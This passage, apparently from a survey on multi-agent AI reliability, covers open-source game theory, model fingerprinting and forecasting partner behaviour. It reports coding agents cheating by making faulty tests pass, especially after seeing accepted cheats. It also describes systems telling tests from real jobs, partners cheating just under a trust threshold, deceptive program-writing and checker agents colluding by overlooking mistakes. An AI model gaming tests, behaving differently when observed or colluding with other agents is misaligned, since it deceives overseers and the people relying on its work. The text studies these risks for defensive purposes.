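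This arrangement fails if the two texts differ by a single space. A more robust program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two copies of this program cooperate if each can search for long enough proofs, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the proof checker Lean to confirm this outcome and those of many other match-ups between programs.

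Language models can predict what a program will do by reading its code, without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% when random strings replaced every name. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

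Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got the correct answers by running the programs, so an agent that could also run them would not need to read the code for this question. Reading is more useful for situations nobody has thought to test. For example, a rule to defect after round 50 is visible in the code but has no effect in a ten-round trial. An agent built on a language model is harder to understand by reading its code, which may contain little more than instructions and a list of tools, while most of its behavior depends on billions of numerical weights. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between the simple programs they study and language models.

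### Hidden instructions, tools and updates

The owner of an AI service can give the underlying model instructions that outsiders never see. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tried to identify models under 18 sets of such instructions. Its method asks the service a question from the service's field, such as medicine or programming. It then compares the service's responses with those of each candidate model on that question, on continuing the service's answer and on follow-up questions. The method ranked the right model first among 27 candidates 80.6% of the time, against 48.1% for the baseline method.

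An orchestrator needs more than this, because the method is designed to recognize a model regardless of its instructions. Suppose two services run the same model, but one owner tells it to check every result and the other tells it to finish as cheaply as possible. A perfect identification method would identify both as the same model, even though their delivery rates could be very different.

Tools create a similar problem. Meng and colleagues rightly forbid number-generating tools in their prompts, because numbers from such a tool would reveal little about the model's habits. In real work, a coding model that can run its code before submitting it may be much more reliable than the same model without that ability, so a trial without the tool would measure a different system.

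The system may also change after the orchestrator probes it. Li and colleagues assume that the model stays the same during a short exchange because updates usually take longer to deploy. That assumption is reasonable for a few minutes of questions but not for an orchestrator that relies on last month's results.

Checking the model's identity regularly would catch some changes. If errors are independent, then at the accuracy Meng and colleagues report, a daily check using one answer would raise a false alarm about every 14 days, and a daily check using four answers would raise one about every 35 days. These checks could miss a change in instructions, which can alter how a system works without changing its preferences among numbers.

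### Telling a test from a real job

Trial jobs show how a system will handle real ones only if it treats the two alike. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If each player can make its program take any action without changing what the other player observes about it, then reading the available information cannot support any pure-strategy outcome that isn't already an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is for both players to defect.

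Duclaux and colleagues give testing as an example. If an agent observes a system only on a set of test inputs, the system can behave differently on all other inputs without the agent noticing. Testing can deter cheating only if the system cannot tell test inputs from those it meets in real use. They connect this to evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested.

In the reliance game, 385 successful trial jobs in a row would put the failure rate below about 0.8% with 95% confidence, but only for jobs that the system treats like the trials. If it can tell real jobs from trials, the trials set no limit on how often it will fail at real ones. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if trial jobs are shorter and clearer than real ones. Thoroughly checking a random sample of real jobs avoids this problem, but the orchestrator takes the loss from any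 failures it finds.

### Behavior that depends on company

A system can also behave differently because of the other agents around it, even if it never recognizes that it is being tested. Vaid gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to explain the problem if they could not complete the task. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

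OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 4% of agents that saw only honest work cheated, compared with the 94% already mentioned for those that saw an accepted cheat. An orchestrator that tested the model working alone would forecast a 93% delivery rate and expect to earn 0.72 per job in the reliance game. If the model saw an accepted cheat, it would deliver 6% of the time and the orchestrator would lose 2.76 per job. Further tests of the model working alone would only make the orchestrator more confident in its 93% forecast.

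Models differ in how strongly they respond. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheat | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% cheat | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% cheat | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so one delivery rate would be enough to describe it in this respect. By contrast, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.6-terra fall from above the 75% threshold to below it after a single accepted cheat.

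The 44% for gpt-5.6-luna is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Most of the difference is probably due to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. A tester could easily leave out such a sentence without realizing that it mattered.

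Better supervision did not fully solve the problem. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. An orchestrator may therefore need to know what an agent's teammates have tried, including rejected work, to forecast that agent's behavior.

### Knowing the model but averaging over situations

Probing can divide opponents into finer classes more easily than it can divide situations. The number of widely used models is limited, and one response can often distinguish among dozens of them. But nobody can list all the situations that matter. If ten yes-or-no features might affect a system's behavior, they form 1,024 combinations, and measuring each combination with 385 queries would take 394,240 queries per model.

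Changing one feature at a time would require only 11 sets of queries, or 4,235 in total, but could miss features that matter in combination. For example, Vaid found that after a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it had been labeled as accepted. An orchestrator that tested warnings only with unlabeled cheats would greatly overestimate the effect of warnings.

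An agent can therefore know exactly which model it faces and still use a coarse forecast. Suppose an orchestrator keeps a separate record for gpt-5.6-luna but pools jobs done alone with jobs done after an accepted cheat. At Vaid's rates, the average delivery rate stays above 75% as long as fewer than about 21% of jobs follow an accepted cheat. The orchestrator relies on the model in both situations when the share is below that level and in neither when it is above. Because each model has its own class, the orchestrator's partition of opponents looks as fine as possible, so the remaining error could be hard to notice.

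Pooling situations can also be more dangerous than pooling opponents. It can push an agent below its security level even when its average is correct, as with the partner that delivered on small jobs and cheated on large ones. Probing that only identifies opponents does not fix this.

An orchestrator can do better by using its queries to look for situations where the partner's behavior changes. Fukushima and Puphal's analysis of Hanabi suggests that a few good distinctions may be enough. Running a copy of the partner with the same instructions, tools, memory and messages would reveal more, because it would test the partner in its current situation. But few vendors are likely to share all of this, and the situation may change before the partner acts.

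### When both sides probe

A partner can also probe the orchestrator. Suppose the partner learns that the orchestrator relies on any system that delivers more than 75% of the time. If the partner wants to cheat as often as possible without losing the work, it can deliver on 76% of jobs. The orchestrator then earns only 0.04 per job, even if its forecast is exactly right. It would do better by visibly committing to rely only on systems that deliver at least 95% of the time. If the partner still found the work worthwhile at that rate, the orchestrator would earn at least 0.8 per job. An agent therefore benefits from letting others learn its rule when the rule gives them a reason to treat it well.

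When two programs simulate each other, each simulation contains another simulation, so the process may never end. One solution is for each program to cooperate with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise run the other program and copy its choice. Two such programs always end up cooperating, after an average of 20 steps. Against a program that always defects, such a program defects 95% of the time.

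Agents that read descriptions of each other's strategies can get stuck in a similar loop. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports a tournament between nine strategies written in ordinary English. One player either splits a sum equally or keeps it all, and a language model makes that choice by reading the other player's strategy and applying the player's own. One strategy, Mirror, shares only with those that would share with it. When two copies of Mirror met, the language model chose to share, but the text alone did not determine this result, because taking was equally consistent with the rule.

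Mirror came first in the tournament, while the strategy that always shares came eighth and the one that always takes came ninth. Being easy to read helped because, with a sum of 60 and Glass's payoffs, a strategy gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. A cooperative strategy therefore loses much more by being mistaken for a selfish one than by sharing with an undeserving opponent. Unlike a program that compares texts, a language model can recognize the same strategy in different words, but it sometimes misreads cooperative strategies.

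Agents that know others will read their code may write it to mislead them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program. Agents told to use deception attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

Cooperation does not always require complete knowledge of the other side. Duclaux and colleagues model programs that have only partial information about each other, such as which model family the other belongs to. Each program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity. The researchers measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes.

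Eight simple programs played the prisoner's dilemma in the model. In one version, information reflected how similarly programs behave, and programs required a probability of at least 80% before cooperating. Every equilibrium led to mutual defection at 47% transparency, but at 48% full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a probability of 50% needed 14% transparency, while those that required certainty needed complete transparency.

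A small improvement in what agents can learn about each other can thus change the outcome completely, and not always for the better. If a developer uses one AI agent to check another's work, the checker may cooperate with the other agent by overlooking its mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers control how much agents can learn about each other.
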